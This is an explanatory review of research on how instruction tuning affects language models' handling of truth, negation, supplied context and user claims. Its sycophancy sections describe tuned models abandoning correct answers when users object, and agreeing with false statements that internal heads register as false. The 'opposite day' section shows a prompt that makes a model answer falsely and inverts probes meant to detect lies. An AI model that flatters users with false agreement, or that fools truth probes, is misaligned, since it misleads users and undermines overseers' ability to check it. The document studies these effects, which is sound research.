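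Du and colleagues excluded one tuned model, a Mistral model with supervised tuning only, because its probes did no better than guessing. The omission is awkward because near-chance probes would be expected if tuning had damaged the representation of truth. The model still judged most other kinds of statement well when given four worked examples, so any damage didn't affect its answers on those. With that model excluded, the claim that tuning preserves the truth direction rests on three tuned models from two families.

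The claim also concerns truth in the world. The probes were tested on direct assertions, without a frame such as "It is a myth that", and the labels recorded whether each assertion was correct. A probe trained on the base model may work on the tuned model for "The city of Paris is in France" but still fail for "It is a myth that the Lorn bridge opened in 1931".

### Following instructions after training on responses alone

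By 2023, researchers had found that about a thousand well-chosen pairs of requests and responses could turn a base model into a usable assistant. That seemed too few examples to teach the model what requests mean. To test whether the requests were needed, Hewitt and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B and an early OLMo model on 1,030 responses with the requests deleted. Hewitt had expected the resulting models to produce nonsense.

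Another language model judged which of two replies to a request was better, with a correction for length. Each model was compared with a normally tuned version of itself, so 50% would mean the two were equally good. The base Llama model won 2.4% of the time and the response-only model won 43.3%. The OLMo versions won 4.7% and 43.7%. Slightly under 10% of the training responses began by rephrasing the request, which might have revealed the request's content to the model, but removing these openings left OLMo's result almost unchanged.

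Their explanation is that the base model already ranks a fitting reply above an unfitting one, as it did in about 80% of the comparisons described earlier, but ranks other kinds of text above both. Training on responses raises the probability of all good replies, and the model then produces the one that fits because the base model already ranked it higher. OLMo's developers did not deliberately include instruction data in its base training, so the result is unlikely to come from hidden instruction tuning.

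The responses used in training don't even have to resemble good answers. After training only to write poems from their titles, Llama won 22.9% of comparisons, and when asked for a recipe or a biography, it wrote one rather than a poem. Training on school maths problems gave 23.7%, but training on chess games gave 2.1%, no better than the base model.

Hewitt and colleagues then replaced training with three handwritten rules. Each rule adds to a token's score, and a score of $r$ multiplies the base model's probability for that token by $e^r$, before the software rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1:

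- The score for ending the reply rises steadily from 0 to 15 over 250 tokens. After 50 tokens it is 3, which makes an ending about 20 times as probable relative to other tokens.
- Fifteen tokens get a fixed change wherever they occur. The opening angle bracket, which base models use to repeat the chat layout, gets −4, a factor of 0.018.
- Any token already in the reply gets −1.5, a factor of 0.22.

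With these rules the base model won 24.4% of comparisons. None of the rules depends on the request, so the base model must be what makes the reply relevant to it. Hewitt doubts that tuning learns these particular rules, and uses them only to show that a simple change can be enough to make a base model follow instructions.

An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, independently ran the response-only experiment at about the same time, on four newer models and three sets of responses. Human raters accepted 84% of the replies from a response-only Gemma model with 2 billion weights and 90% from one with 9 billion. When the researchers added refusals with explanations to the training responses, still without requests, the models learned to refuse unsafe requests nearly as often as normally tuned models. The tuning alone can't have taught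 them which requests those refusals answered.

Tuning didn't make these models more knowledgeable either. On six tests of knowledge and reasoning, the untuned Llama 3.1 8B averaged 59.9%, compared with 56.2% after normal tuning and 54.1% after response-only tuning. But models followed detailed requests better after normal tuning than after response-only tuning. Llama met 77% of the separate requirements in a set of complex requests after normal tuning and 69% after response-only tuning, and for Gemma the figures were 79% and 74%. When one request asked for keywords in brackets after each question, the response-only model put them in front. Overlooking "after" in a request is similar to overlooking "not" in front of a statement, so paired examples may improve a model's ability to take account of a frame.

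### What the tuning data contain

Instruction data could plausibly teach a model to read statements in a prompt, because many of them are exercises in doing so. According to Hewitt and colleagues, the early collections rewrote existing language-processing tasks as instructions. Such tasks include reading comprehension, which asks about a supplied passage, inference, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, and fact checking, which asks whether evidence supports a claim. Later collections moved towards what users might ask for. The three that An and colleagues used differ greatly in size and origin:

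| Collection | Pairs | Where the pairs came from |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 52,000 | Generated by a language model |
| Dolly | 15,000 | Written by human annotators |
| LIMA | about 1,000 | Stack Exchange, wikiHow, Reddit, an older task collection and the researchers themselves |

The argument from such data runs as follows:

1. The data contain many questions about supplied text.
2. A model gives the right responses a higher probability if it takes account of that text.
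3. Training therefore rewards taking account of supplied text.
4. So tuning is where the model learned to interpret it.

A large number of reading exercises in an instruction-tuning collection doesn't show that tuning taught the model to interpret supplied text, since the exercises would reward an existing ability as readily as a new one. If the base model already interprets supplied text, it can produce the right responses as soon as tuning makes it reply at all, and it has little left to learn from the exercises.

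Models are unlikely to meet negation for the first time in tuning, because base training contains far more of it. *Thunder-NUBench* (So, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that about 25% of sentences in English text contain some form of negation. Ten trillion tokens of English, a realistic amount for base training, would hold around 500 billion sentences of 20 tokens, 125 billion of them with a negation. Alpaca would add only 52,000 examples, even if every pair in it contained a negation. These counts overstate the advantage of base training, because much of its text isn't English prose and the next word often doesn't depend on the "not" before it, whereas a tuning example can make the whole response depend on it.

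Response-only training is a better test than counting the exercises, because it removes every supplied passage, claim and question. The resulting models still respond to what a request says, which favours the view that tuning selects an ability over the view that it teaches one. However, the researchers judged these models mostly on everyday requests, such as trip plans and recipes, which a model can often answer acceptably from the topic alone. A response-only model might write a good itinerary for Paris and still answer "Yes" to the Lorn prompt.

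The general form of the selection view is called the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which says that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in base training, while tuning teaches it which formats to use with people. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that critics have rejected the hypothesis because performance on many tasks keeps improving with extensive tuning. The paper instead examines how long a program is needed to get strong performance on a task from a given model. Tuned models needed far shorter programs than their base models to reach the same strong performance. On this account, an ability can already be present in the base model and tuning can still matter a great deal, because an ability that takes a long program to reach is of little use to someone who types a question.

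*On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) found that tuning made requests less probable but, except in Mistral, hardly changed the average probability of responses given their requests. Tuning may still make good replies more likely, because this average covers every token of a response, and Yang and colleagues found that tuning could narrow a model's choices most at the start of a reply. Once a reply is under way, a base model may predict the rest about as well as a tuned one does.

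Other studies found that tuning creates new internal structure. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) reports that a trivial restriction, such as a ban on commas, makes tuned models' replies much shorter and less helpful. Probes found a signature of this collapse in the activations of tuned models, but on base models they did worse than always guessing the average. *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) argues that tuning changes how models process repeated information, and cites earlier work in which tuning adjusted how they relate the words of an instruction to one another. So tuning does more than select a format. But refusal and the collapse under restrictions concern how to reply, and neither is evidence of a new representation of whether a statement is true.

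### Base and tuned models on negation

The bridge prompt depends on the word "not", so tests of negation are the closest to it. An early comparison, *Language models are not naysayers* (2023), included the base model GPT-3 and its tuned version, InstructGPT. According to the summary of its results in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), the models often ignored negation, larger ones did so at least as much, and only instruction tuning reduced the problem. These results show that tuning improved the answers, but not whether the model learned negation during tuning or only began to use what it already knew, since either would raise its score.

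Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, searched the internals of base models for the missing ability to handle negation. They gave six base models 648 pairs of prompts such as "An animal that is an amphibian is a" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". The models preferred the right word in 92–97% of the positive prompts but only 45–58% of the negated ones. One model completed "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird".

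The researchers also measured sensitivity, the share of pairs in which "not" moved the probabilities in the right direction, even if the wrong word remained more probable. Suppose a model gives "bird" 0.60 and "dog" 0.01 after "An animal that can fly is a", and gives them 0.30 and 0.15 after "cannot fly". "Dog" has gone from a sixtieth as probable as "bird" to half as probable, so the pair counts toward sensitivity, although the model still wrongly favors "bird". Sensitivity was between 95% and 98% in all six models.

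Zhou and colleagues argue that something in later layers overrides the effect of "not". They blocked attention, the step that brings in information from earlier tokens, in the later layers at the last token of the prompt. Accuracy on the negated prompts rose to between 64% and 69%. They report results for the best starting layer in each model, so the gains look somewhat larger than they would with a layer chosen in advance. Still, blocking attention can't teach a model what "not" means, so at least some of the ability must have been there already.

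In Llama 3.1 8B, a simple classifier could detect by the fourth layer whether a phrase followed "not". Around the middle layers, attention began to promote words for the opposite, such as "solid" after "not gas". This is stronger evidence than detection of "not" alone, because the promoted words depend on what the sentence denies. But it doesn't show that the model represents a whole statement as false. In an example from So and colleagues, "He submitted the report and did not attend the meeting", the "not" reverses only part of the original sentence. A model that handled single phrases correctly could still get such a sentence wrong.

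Tuned models don't handle negation well, which suggests that tuning has to do more than select this ability. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, took questions that a model had answered correctly, such as "What is the capital of Spain?", and inserted a negation: "What is not the capital of Spain?" Eight tuned models, including recent commercial ones, repeated their original answer in 37–71% of cases. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 40% and GPT-5.6 Luna in 52%. Some of these repeats may be reasonable, since an assistant might treat such an odd question as a typing error. But models repeated the original answer especially often when it was also the answer they tended to give to negated questions in general, and assuming a typing error wouldn't explain that.

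Yoon and colleagues found a pattern inside the tuned models much like the one in the base models. In Gemma 3 12B, "not" shifted the activations at the end of the prompt in a similar direction across very different questions. When they subtracted this shift from prompts that the model had handled correctly, the model reverted to the original answer in up to 49% of cases. The model failed more often when it was more confident of the original answer. In both studies, the negation affected the models' activations, but a strong association often still determined the answer.

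The two studies disagree about the mechanism. Zhou and colleagues found that base models mainly build a representation of the opposite, while Yoon and colleagues found that tuned models suppress the original answer and promote a favoured alternative. Tuning may not explain this difference, because the tasks also differ. "Not a gas" has an obvious opposite, unlike "not the capital of Spain". For the same reason, the base Llama 3.1 8B's score of 50.5% in one study can't be compared with the tuned version's 71% repeat rate in the other.

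Training on negation can raise models' scores on negation benchmarks. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (2026) reports that older models, which read text in both directions, reached accuracies above 99% on parts of two such benchmarks after training on the benchmarks' own examples. Such training may teach a general skill or only patterns specific to one benchmark. The 2026 benchmark paper on probability describes an earlier study with about 400,000 sentences in which further training helped but didn't solve the problem. More tuning could therefore plausibly teach models to handle negation better, even if base models already have part of this ability.

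*Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) tested a related ability, keeping track of facts stated in a story, in OLMo 2 models before and after tuning. An explicit test asked the model an open question about the story, while an implicit test didn't require it to answer questions. Tuning raised explicit scores by up to 52.4 percentage points. It didn't improve implicit scores and sometimes lowered them, for example from 88.5% to 78.0% in the model with 1 billion weights.

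The base models could already follow the story, but an experimenter who used only the explicit test would have concluded that tuning taught them to do it.

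## Statements that contradict what the model has learned

Suppose that a prompt contains this passage: "Sound travels through a vacuum. Two astronauts who drift apart on a spacewalk can therefore shout to each other." A user could then ask three questions:

1. What does the passage say about sound in a vacuum?
2. Is that true?
3. Does sound travel through a vacuum?

According to the passage, sound travels through a vacuum, which is false. The right answer to the last question is "No" if the user is asking an assistant about physics and "Yes" if the question is part of a reading exercise.

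A model has learned about sound in a vacuum but not about the Lorn bridge. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) uses the term "knowledge conflict" for such a case, in which a factual question follows a text that contradicts the known answer. Experiments on these conflicts usually include only a question like the last one and measure context reliance as the share of answers that agree with the text. The table uses four imaginary models to show why this share isn't enough.

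| Model | What does the passage say? | Is that true? | Does sound travel through a vacuum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the passage | That it does | Yes | Yes |
| Uses only stored knowledge | That it doesn't | No | No |
| Separates the two, acts as an assistant | That it does | No | No |
| Separates the two, does a reading exercise | That it does | No | Yes |

On the last question alone, context reliance is 0% for both the good assistant and the model that uses only stored knowledge, although the second model can't report what it has just read. Context reliance is 100% for both the model that believes the passage and the one doing a reading exercise.

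### Context reliance during instruction tuning

Many requests come with a text to work on, so one might expect tuning to raise context reliance. Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, tracked it while they tuned three base models (Llama 2 7B, Pythia 6.9B and Mistral 7B) on three instruction collections (TULU, UltraChat and Alpaca). They used three sets of conflicts:

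- **Biographies** of 500 real people, with details such as names and achievements swapped.
- **World facts**, 400 questions about passages of invented world events.
- **Quotations**, where the request forces a wrong ending onto a famous saying, such as "heavy" after "Absence makes the heart grow".

A reply counted as following the prompt if it contained the answer that the prompt called for. In the main result, the share of Llama 2's replies that followed the prompt rose from 30% to 60% early in tuning, then fell to about 35%. On the world facts it rose from 40% to almost 90% before declining, and on the quotations it rose from 40% to 70%. The peak often came well before the model had seen all the tuning data once. Meanwhile, average scores kept rising on standard tests, including one of reading comprehension with accurate passages. The same rise and fall appeared across the models and collections,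 and telling the model to prioritize the passage didn't prevent it.

The final 35% is still slightly above the base model's 30%, so in this case tuning reduced context reliance only relative to its peak. The base model's score is also hard to interpret, because a base model can continue a question with another question. That output contains neither the passage's answer nor the one the model has learned, and it scores zero for context reliance. Part of the early rise may therefore come from the model learning to reply at all, but this can't explain the later fall.

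### Passages that repeat what the model knows

Goyal and colleagues tested several explanations for the fall in context reliance, mostly with Llama 2 and Alpaca. To check whether tuning had taught the model the facts that the test passages contradicted, they removed the 5% of examples that mentioned countries or capitals. Context reliance on questions about capitals still fell. To check whether the cause was too few examples with a passage, they kept only the roughly 30% of Alpaca that had one, and context reliance still fell. It fell even when they tuned the model on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset in which the passage always contains the answer word for word.

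The difference came from whether the model needed the passage. A question about which country Lionel Messi plays for may come with an overview of his career, but the model has already learned the answer. It does need the passage if the request is to rank players by a table of scores. To separate these cases, the researchers measured how well the model predicted each response without the passage, and dropped the quarter of examples it predicted best. Context reliance then barely fell on Alpaca and didn't fall at all on SQuAD.

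They explain this with a one-layer model that reads three tokens, such as "Bangkok Thailand capital": a context $c$, a subject $s$ and a relation $r$. The right answer in training is always the context token. The model's scores for the possible answers are

$$z = \alpha_c V(c) + \alpha_s V(s) + \alpha_r V(r),$$

where each $\alpha$ is the attention that the model pays to a token and each $V$ is the set of scores which that token contributes. The argument goes as follows:

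1. If the model doesn't know the fact, the subject gives no clue to the answer. The loss is high, and the model can lower it by attending more to the context.
2. If the model knows the fact, the subject already points to the answer. The loss is low, so these examples hardly affect the first updates.
3. Early tuning therefore moves attention to the context.
4. As it does, the loss on unknown facts shrinks, and so does their influence on further updates.
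5. The known facts now have more influence. In these examples the subject is a stronger clue than the context, so they pull attention back to the subject.
6. In a conflict, context and subject point to different answers. More attention to the subject makes the stored answer more likely.

Let $w$ be the share of attention on the context and $1-w$ the share on the subject, ignoring any attention to the relation. Suppose full attention to the context adds 3 to the right answer's score, while full attention to the subject adds 8 if the model knows the fact and nothing if it doesn't. With one rival answer that scores 0, the slope of the loss with respect to $w$ measures how strongly training on each kind of example changes $w$.

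| Stage | $w$ | Unknown facts: push towards context | Known facts: push towards subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of tuning | 0.2 | 1.06 | 0.005 |
| After early updates | 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Same, with unknown facts partly memorised | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

In this toy version, small updates would raise $w$ to about 0.93, where the two pushes balance, and it would stay there. Attention falls back only if an update overshoots or something else changes. In the last row, the model has begun to memorise the answers to the examples with unknown facts, so the subject now adds 2 in those examples. Goyal and colleagues prove that tuning can have this effect when it also adjusts the weights that store facts. Their main proof keeps those weights frozen and covers a reversal between the first two updates, for some learning rate but not for every one. The filtering experiments are better evidence for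 the explanation than the proof, because they used a real model and the fall disappeared when the suspected cause was removed.

Two other studies also indicate that the effect of tuning on a model's reliance on supplied text depends on the tuning data. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, found that tuned models got worse at using supplied text when the prompt was in the chat template. The 2024 version, *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, reports that few examples in three tuning collections depended on the user's text, which might teach a model to give that text less weight. When the researchers marked the dependent examples with a special token during tuning, the models learned to focus more on the text when the token was present. Lee, Yoon and colleagues, in *Instruction Tuning with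 and without Context*, found that models tuned on examples with supplied text rely more on that kind of text and less on stored knowledge.

### Short claims and longer passages

Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, compared finished base and tuned models from three families, each with 3 or 4 billion weights. They presented the same false claim in two ways. The terse version was "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball." The longer version first described him as a professional player drafted into the NBA. The table gives the share of prompts on which each model followed the false claim.

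| Model | Terse: base | Terse: tuned | Longer: base | Longer: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% | 26% | 98% | 95% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 65% | 22% | 100% | 88% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87% | 37% | 100% | 99% |

The tuned models rejected most of the terse contradictions but accepted nearly all of the longer ones. Pandere and colleagues interpret this as scepticism towards unsupported claims. That may be right, but the longer version also repeats the claim, since it calls Messi a basketball player and then ends with a sentence much like the terse one. A tendency to repeat words from the prompt would also produce some of this difference. An experiment that repeated the terse sentence three times, without any details, would help distinguish the two explanations.

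The result suggests that the line about the astronauts in the vacuum passage could influence the model more than it should, because it makes the false claim part of a coherent text even though it adds no evidence about sound.

The researchers also looked at attention heads, the parallel units that carry information between tokens within each layer. Earlier work had found some heads that promote the answer in the prompt, called context heads, and others that promote the answer stored in the model. The heads that mattered most were largely the same in the base and tuned versions of a model. Suppressing the five strongest context heads cut the base models' context reliance on terse claims by 31 to 83 percentage points, while suppressing random heads in the same part of the model had almost no effect. Tuning had changed how strongly existing heads acted rather than creating a new set, much as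 Du and colleagues found for the truth direction.

### A direction that selects the source of the answer

If the same parts of a model handle conflicts before and after tuning, there might be one place in the model that determines whether it answers from the prompt or from what it has learned. Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) looked for such a place in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*. Their prompts contained a false statement, an instruction and a question, for example "The capital of France is London", then either "Ignore the context" or "Only listen to the context", then "What is the capital of France?" A model got credit only if it answered "Paris" under the first instruction and "London" under the second. This scoring avoids the problem with a single figure for context reliance, because a model scores zero if it always follows the context or always ignores it.

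Llama 3.1 8B Instruct solved about 90% of such pairs after further training on the task. The researchers then searched for the switch in three steps:

1. They ran the model on two prompts that differed only in the instruction, and copied the output of attention at the last token from one run into the other. Copying it in layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer. The answer itself became readable only in later layers, around layer 24, so the earlier layers seem to carry the choice between sources and not the word "Paris" or "London".
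2. They looked for a single direction $u$ in the activations after layer 16. They replaced only the part of an activation that lay along $u$ with the corresponding part from the other run, and adjusted $u$ until the replacement made the model give the other run's answer.
3. They deleted the instruction from the prompt and set the amount along $u$ by hand, to 6 for the text and −6 for stored knowledge.

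For an activation $h$ and a direction $u$ of length 1, the last step gives

$$\tilde{h} = h + (k - u^\top h)\,u,$$

where $k$ is the chosen value. Suppose again that activations have two numbers, with $h$ = (3, −1) and $u$ = (0.6, 0.8). The amount along $u$ is 3 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 1. Setting it to 6 means adding 5 times $u$, which gives (6, 3). Setting it to −6 gives (−1.2, −6.6). Everything at right angles to $u$ stays as it was.

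Without the instruction, this intervention produced both correct answers in 83% of pairs, compared with 95% for the same model with instructions. The direction also worked in the released tuned model, scoring 73% even though that model had no training on the task.

The direction also works in the base model if the prompt begins with worked examples. With ten examples, the base Llama 3.1 8B scored higher than the specially trained model did under the same intervention. Without examples it scored 0%, which Minder and colleagues attribute to its lack of training in following instructions. Examples don't change the weights, so the base model must already contain something that responds to this direction, and the examples probably get it to answer the question. The direction did little in a base model that the researchers had trained on the task, perhaps because that training had moved its weights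 furthest from those of the model where they found the direction. They repeated the search in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B and again found directions that carried over to the base models.

This direction governs how much the model relies on context, which is different from truth. Setting it to −6 may change the model's answer from "Yes" to "No" when the question is whether sound travels through a vacuum, but this doesn't necessarily change how the model represents what the passage asserts. To check, one could set the direction to −6 and ask what the passage says. If the model then reported that sound doesn't travel through a vacuum, the intervention would have damaged its reading of the passage instead of selecting between the passage and what the model has learned.

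The models were also better at repeating an answer than at reasoning from a false premise. In arithmetic problems, they did better when the text gave the final answer, as in "(5+1)/2 = 7", than when it changed only an intermediate result, as in "5+1 = 8". So high context reliance on questions like the one about Paris may partly reflect copying, and doesn't show that a model would work out what the passage implies.

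### False beliefs in the first and third person

False statements often come from users, who may present them as beliefs. The answer to "I believe that sound travels through a vacuum. Do I believe that sound travels through a vacuum?" is "Yes", even though the claim about sound is false, because the question is about what the user believes according to the text.

Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, tested this with KaBLE, a benchmark of 13,000 questions. The 15 models they tested confirmed 92.1% of users' true beliefs but only 54.4% of their false ones. When the false belief belonged to someone else, as in "James believes", the models confirmed it 80.7% of the time. The published version, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), extends the test to 24 models, all of which had trouble with first-person false beliefs. GPT-4o's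 accuracy fell from 98.2% to 64.4%, and DeepSeek R1's fell from over 90% to 14.4%.

The published paper's title suggests that the models can't distinguish belief from fact. The results for other people's beliefs make this less likely as a general account, because a model that couldn't make the distinction should do about as badly on James's beliefs as on the user's. A better explanation may be that the models treat a first-person belief as a misconception that an assistant should correct. The model then answers whether sound travels through a vacuum instead of the question it was asked. Similarly, in the experiment by Guo and colleagues, tuned models answered a quoted question before the real one.

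If so, wording should make a difference. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts* (2026) tested 18 verbs of belief, compared instructions that required, permitted or forbade fact-checking, and concluded that performance depends on the phrasing. The paper also distinguishes this error, in which the model overrides what a user says they believe, from sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user who is wrong.

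### Agreeing with a user's false claims

Early studies disagreed about whether tuning causes sycophancy, as Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) summarise in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. In 2022, Perez and colleagues found that large base models already tended to agree with a user's stated opinion, and that training on human preferences neither added to this nor removed it. In 2023, Wei and colleagues found the same tendency in Google's large base models and reported that instruction tuning strengthened it. The same year, the blogger nostalgebraist reran the opinion test on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy. Other researchers have blamed preference tuning, since people who rate replies may prefer ones that agree with them.

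Yao and colleagues argue that these studies measured different things. An answer changes only if the pressure on it exceeds the model's original lead for that answer, so a model can change its answers less often simply because it was more certain to begin with. They therefore measured lead and pressure separately, on multiple-choice questions with and without a line such as "I think the answer is B". Write $\hat{a}$ for the model's own answer, $x$ for the suggested one, $p_0$ for the probabilities without the suggestion and $p$ for those with it. Then

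$$\text{push} = \log\frac{p_0(\hat{a})}{p_0(x)} - \log\frac{p(\hat{a})}{p(x)}.$$

Suppose a base model gives its own answer a probability of 0.70 and option B 0.10, so its lead is log 7 = 1.95. After the suggestion, the probabilities are 0.45 and 0.35 and the lead is 0.25, so the push is 1.70. A tuned model that starts at 0.97 and 0.01 has a lead of 4.57. The same push reduces that lead to 2.87, which leaves the model's own answer almost 18 times as likely as option B. Neither model changes its answer, but a slightly stronger push would change the base model's answer and not the tuned model's.

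The study covers 13 models from five lineages, mostly with 7 or 8 billion parameters, including base models, models after supervised and preference tuning, and released versions. In every base model, an option became more likely when someone in the prompt endorsed it, and a professor's endorsement had a larger effect than that of a stranger described as nearly always wrong. Tuning changed the size of these effects but seldom their order. In 196 of 200 comparisons between kinds of suggestion, the same kind had the larger effect in both the base model and its released version. The top answer's lead over the alternatives was also 2 to 20 times as large in tuned models, which is why they changed their answers less often.

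Much of the effect of an endorsement on base models comes from naming the option at all. In a control by Yao and colleagues, the line "One of the listed options is B" had between half and all of the effect of the professor's endorsement, though it asserts nothing about the answer. In the base models, the unreliable stranger's endorsement had about the same effect as this bare mention. Yao and colleagues conclude that base models treat a claim in the prompt as evidence, which overstates the effect of the claim. Subtracting the effect of the mention leaves about one unit of log-odds for a professor or for the user, which is a better estimate of how much weight a base model gives to the claim itself.

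The results were different in conversations where the user challenged a correct answer. When the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," the base models changed 20% or fewer of their answers at nearly every level of certainty. The tuned models changed over half of their least certain answers and between 6% and 52% of their most certain ones. When the user instead named a wrong option, the tuned models switched to it in 61–100% of cases, compared with 12–52% when the same sentence came before the question. Some switched nearly as often when they had been certain as when they hadn't, but Qwen 2.5 Instruct kept about three quarters of its most certain answers.

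The tuned models were more likely than the base models to agree with a user's false objection, but a claim placed before the question changed their answers less often. The base models might have repeated their earlier answers because repetition is common in text, not because they had weighed the objection. OLMo 2, one of the base models, stopped answering with a letter in the second turn, so the researchers had to leave it out.

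The rates also depend heavily on the model and on which questions the researchers count. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) screened its questions first and found that an objection without reasons overturned 38.6% of answers in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 10.7% in a tuned Mistral 7B and 0.8% in a tuned Gemma 2 9B. Training details may explain some of this variation. In Yao and colleagues' data, preference tuning reduced capitulation in one lineage and increased it in another. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) offers a possible reason. Developers often use one model to write the preferred responses and another to write the rejected ones. The newly tuned model tended to agree with users more as the gap in sycophancy between the preferred responses' model and the rejected responses' model increased.

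A model's agreement with a claim doesn't show that it has come to represent the claim as true. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) examined twelve open models and found that a small set of attention heads responds to false statements and also drives agreement with them. New tuning cut sycophantic replies about tenfold between the 70-billion-weight versions of Llama 3.1 and 3.3, but the heads remained, and intervening on them still affected the output. This fits a model that has some record of what is true in the world but gives the expected answer, which here is the one an obliging assistant would give. The results don't require that the models "know" they are wrong, as the title says, because attention heads can respond to false statements without that response amounting to a belief.

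### When deferring to the prompt is the task

How much a model should rely on its context depends on what the user asks. Minder and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant about a newspaper opinion piece. If the user wants a summary of the main argument, the model should follow the article even where it is wrong. If the user then asks for criticisms, with the rest of the prompt unchanged, the model needs its stored knowledge to find them.

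For questions about the world, how far a model should defer to a passage depends on how sure the model is and how reliable the source is. Suppose a source is 19 times as likely to make a claim when the claim is true as when it is false. A model is asked who the mayor of a town is, and it assigns a probability of 0.6 to its stored answer and 0.4 to the person named in a passage from that source. After the model reads the passage, the odds for the stored answer fall from 1.5 to 1.5 / 19 = 0.08, so the passage is about 93% likely to be right and the model should follow it. If the model is instead 99.9% sure that sound doesn't travel through a vacuum and the source contradicts this, the odds fall from 999 to about 53, and the model should keep its answer with 98% confidence. Models with low context reliance therefore do better on tests that pair well-known facts with false passages, while those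 with high context reliance do better on tests of recent changes in office.

A user who only asks "Are you sure?" has given almost no evidence, so a model that was certain of its answer should keep it. Yao and colleagues list this as one of three things a good model would do. The other two are to trust a credible source more than a discredited one, and to yield less the more certain it was of its original answer. None of their 13 models did all three, though each behavior appeared in at least one model.

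*It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) points out that a model may also change its answer because it is unsure, which can be reasonable. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) notes that any new information in the prompt might sway a model, whoever it comes from. An experimenter who attributes the change to sycophancy should therefore show that the same claim has less effect when it comes from someone other than the user.

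Training a model to follow its prompt more closely can make it less accurate, even when the prompt is correct. Goyal and colleagues added question-answering examples with false passages to the Alpaca dataset, increasing its size by 10%, and trained the model to give the answers in those passages. The model then relied on the prompt more for the biographies, which resemble the added examples, but not for the quotations. On SQuAD, where the passages are accurate, its score fell from 76% to 62%, which suggests that it had partly learned to avoid answers it already knew.

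## Instructions, roles and fiction around a statement

A user can tell a model to lie, give it a character to play or have it write a story. Any of these can make "Yes" the expected answer to a question whose true answer is "No". When the model then replies "Yes", its activations might still represent "No" as the factual answer, or they might have changed along with the reply. If they have changed, a probe used as a lie detector could classify the lie as true.

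### Opposite day

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied this mainly in the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 27B. A language model wrote yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space, and then reworded each one to reverse the correct answer, so "Yes" was right about half the time. The researchers ran Gemma on both replies to each question and saved the activation at the word "Yes" or "No". They supplied the replies themselves so they could compare a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question, regardless of which one Gemma would have given. They then trained a logistic regression probe to tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

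They summarised the probe's results with a margin. Write $\phi(q_i, a_i^+)$ for the probe's score for the correct answer to question $i$, before the logistic function turns it into a probability, and $\phi(q_i, a_i^-)$ for its score for the incorrect answer. Then

$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\right].$$

If the probe scores "No" at 3 and "Yes" at −2 on the question about sound, that question adds 5 to the margin. A negative margin means the probe scores false answers higher than true ones overall.

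The "opposite day" prompt consists of three short exchanges. In the first, the user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer, and the model's scripted reply denies that it is opposite day. The other two show the model giving wrong answers, such as that all Fortune 500 companies are based in Antarctica. After this prompt, Gemma's accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0% to 11.8%. The probe, which the researchers had trained without the prompt, also inverted. Its margin shrank after the announcement and turned negative after the examples. A similar probe for ethical and unethical answers inverted too, and both results recurred, with more noise, in Qwen3 14B.

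In an ordinary prompt, the true answer is also the expected one, so the probe may have been detecting which answer was expected rather than which was true. Lampinen and colleagues suspected this and retrained the probe on ordinary and opposite-day versions of the questions together, always labelling the answers by whether they were factually correct.

A toy example shows what this should achieve. Suppose each answer's activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 if the answer is true and −1 if it is false. The second is 3 if the answer is the expected one and −3 if it isn't. For simplicity, both probes use the difference of means.

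| Prompt | True answer | False answer | Margin, first probe (2, 6) | Margin, retrained probe (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (1, 3) | (−1, −3) | 40 | 4 |
| Opposite day | (1, −3) | (−1, 3) | −32 | 4 |

The first probe relies mostly on the second number, and its output inverts on opposite day. The retrained probe can't use the second number, because that number indicates the wrong answer in half of the training data. If the first number records what is true in the world, the retrained probe should work under other frames too.

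### Conversations that invert the retrained probe

The researchers tested the retrained probe on two conversations. In one, a published exchange, a model discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. Gemma had produced neither conversation, but the researchers placed them in its prompt as though it had, then tested it on general questions and on questions about the topic. The table shows Gemma's accuracy in percent.

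| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| What kind of system the model is | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | – | 0 |

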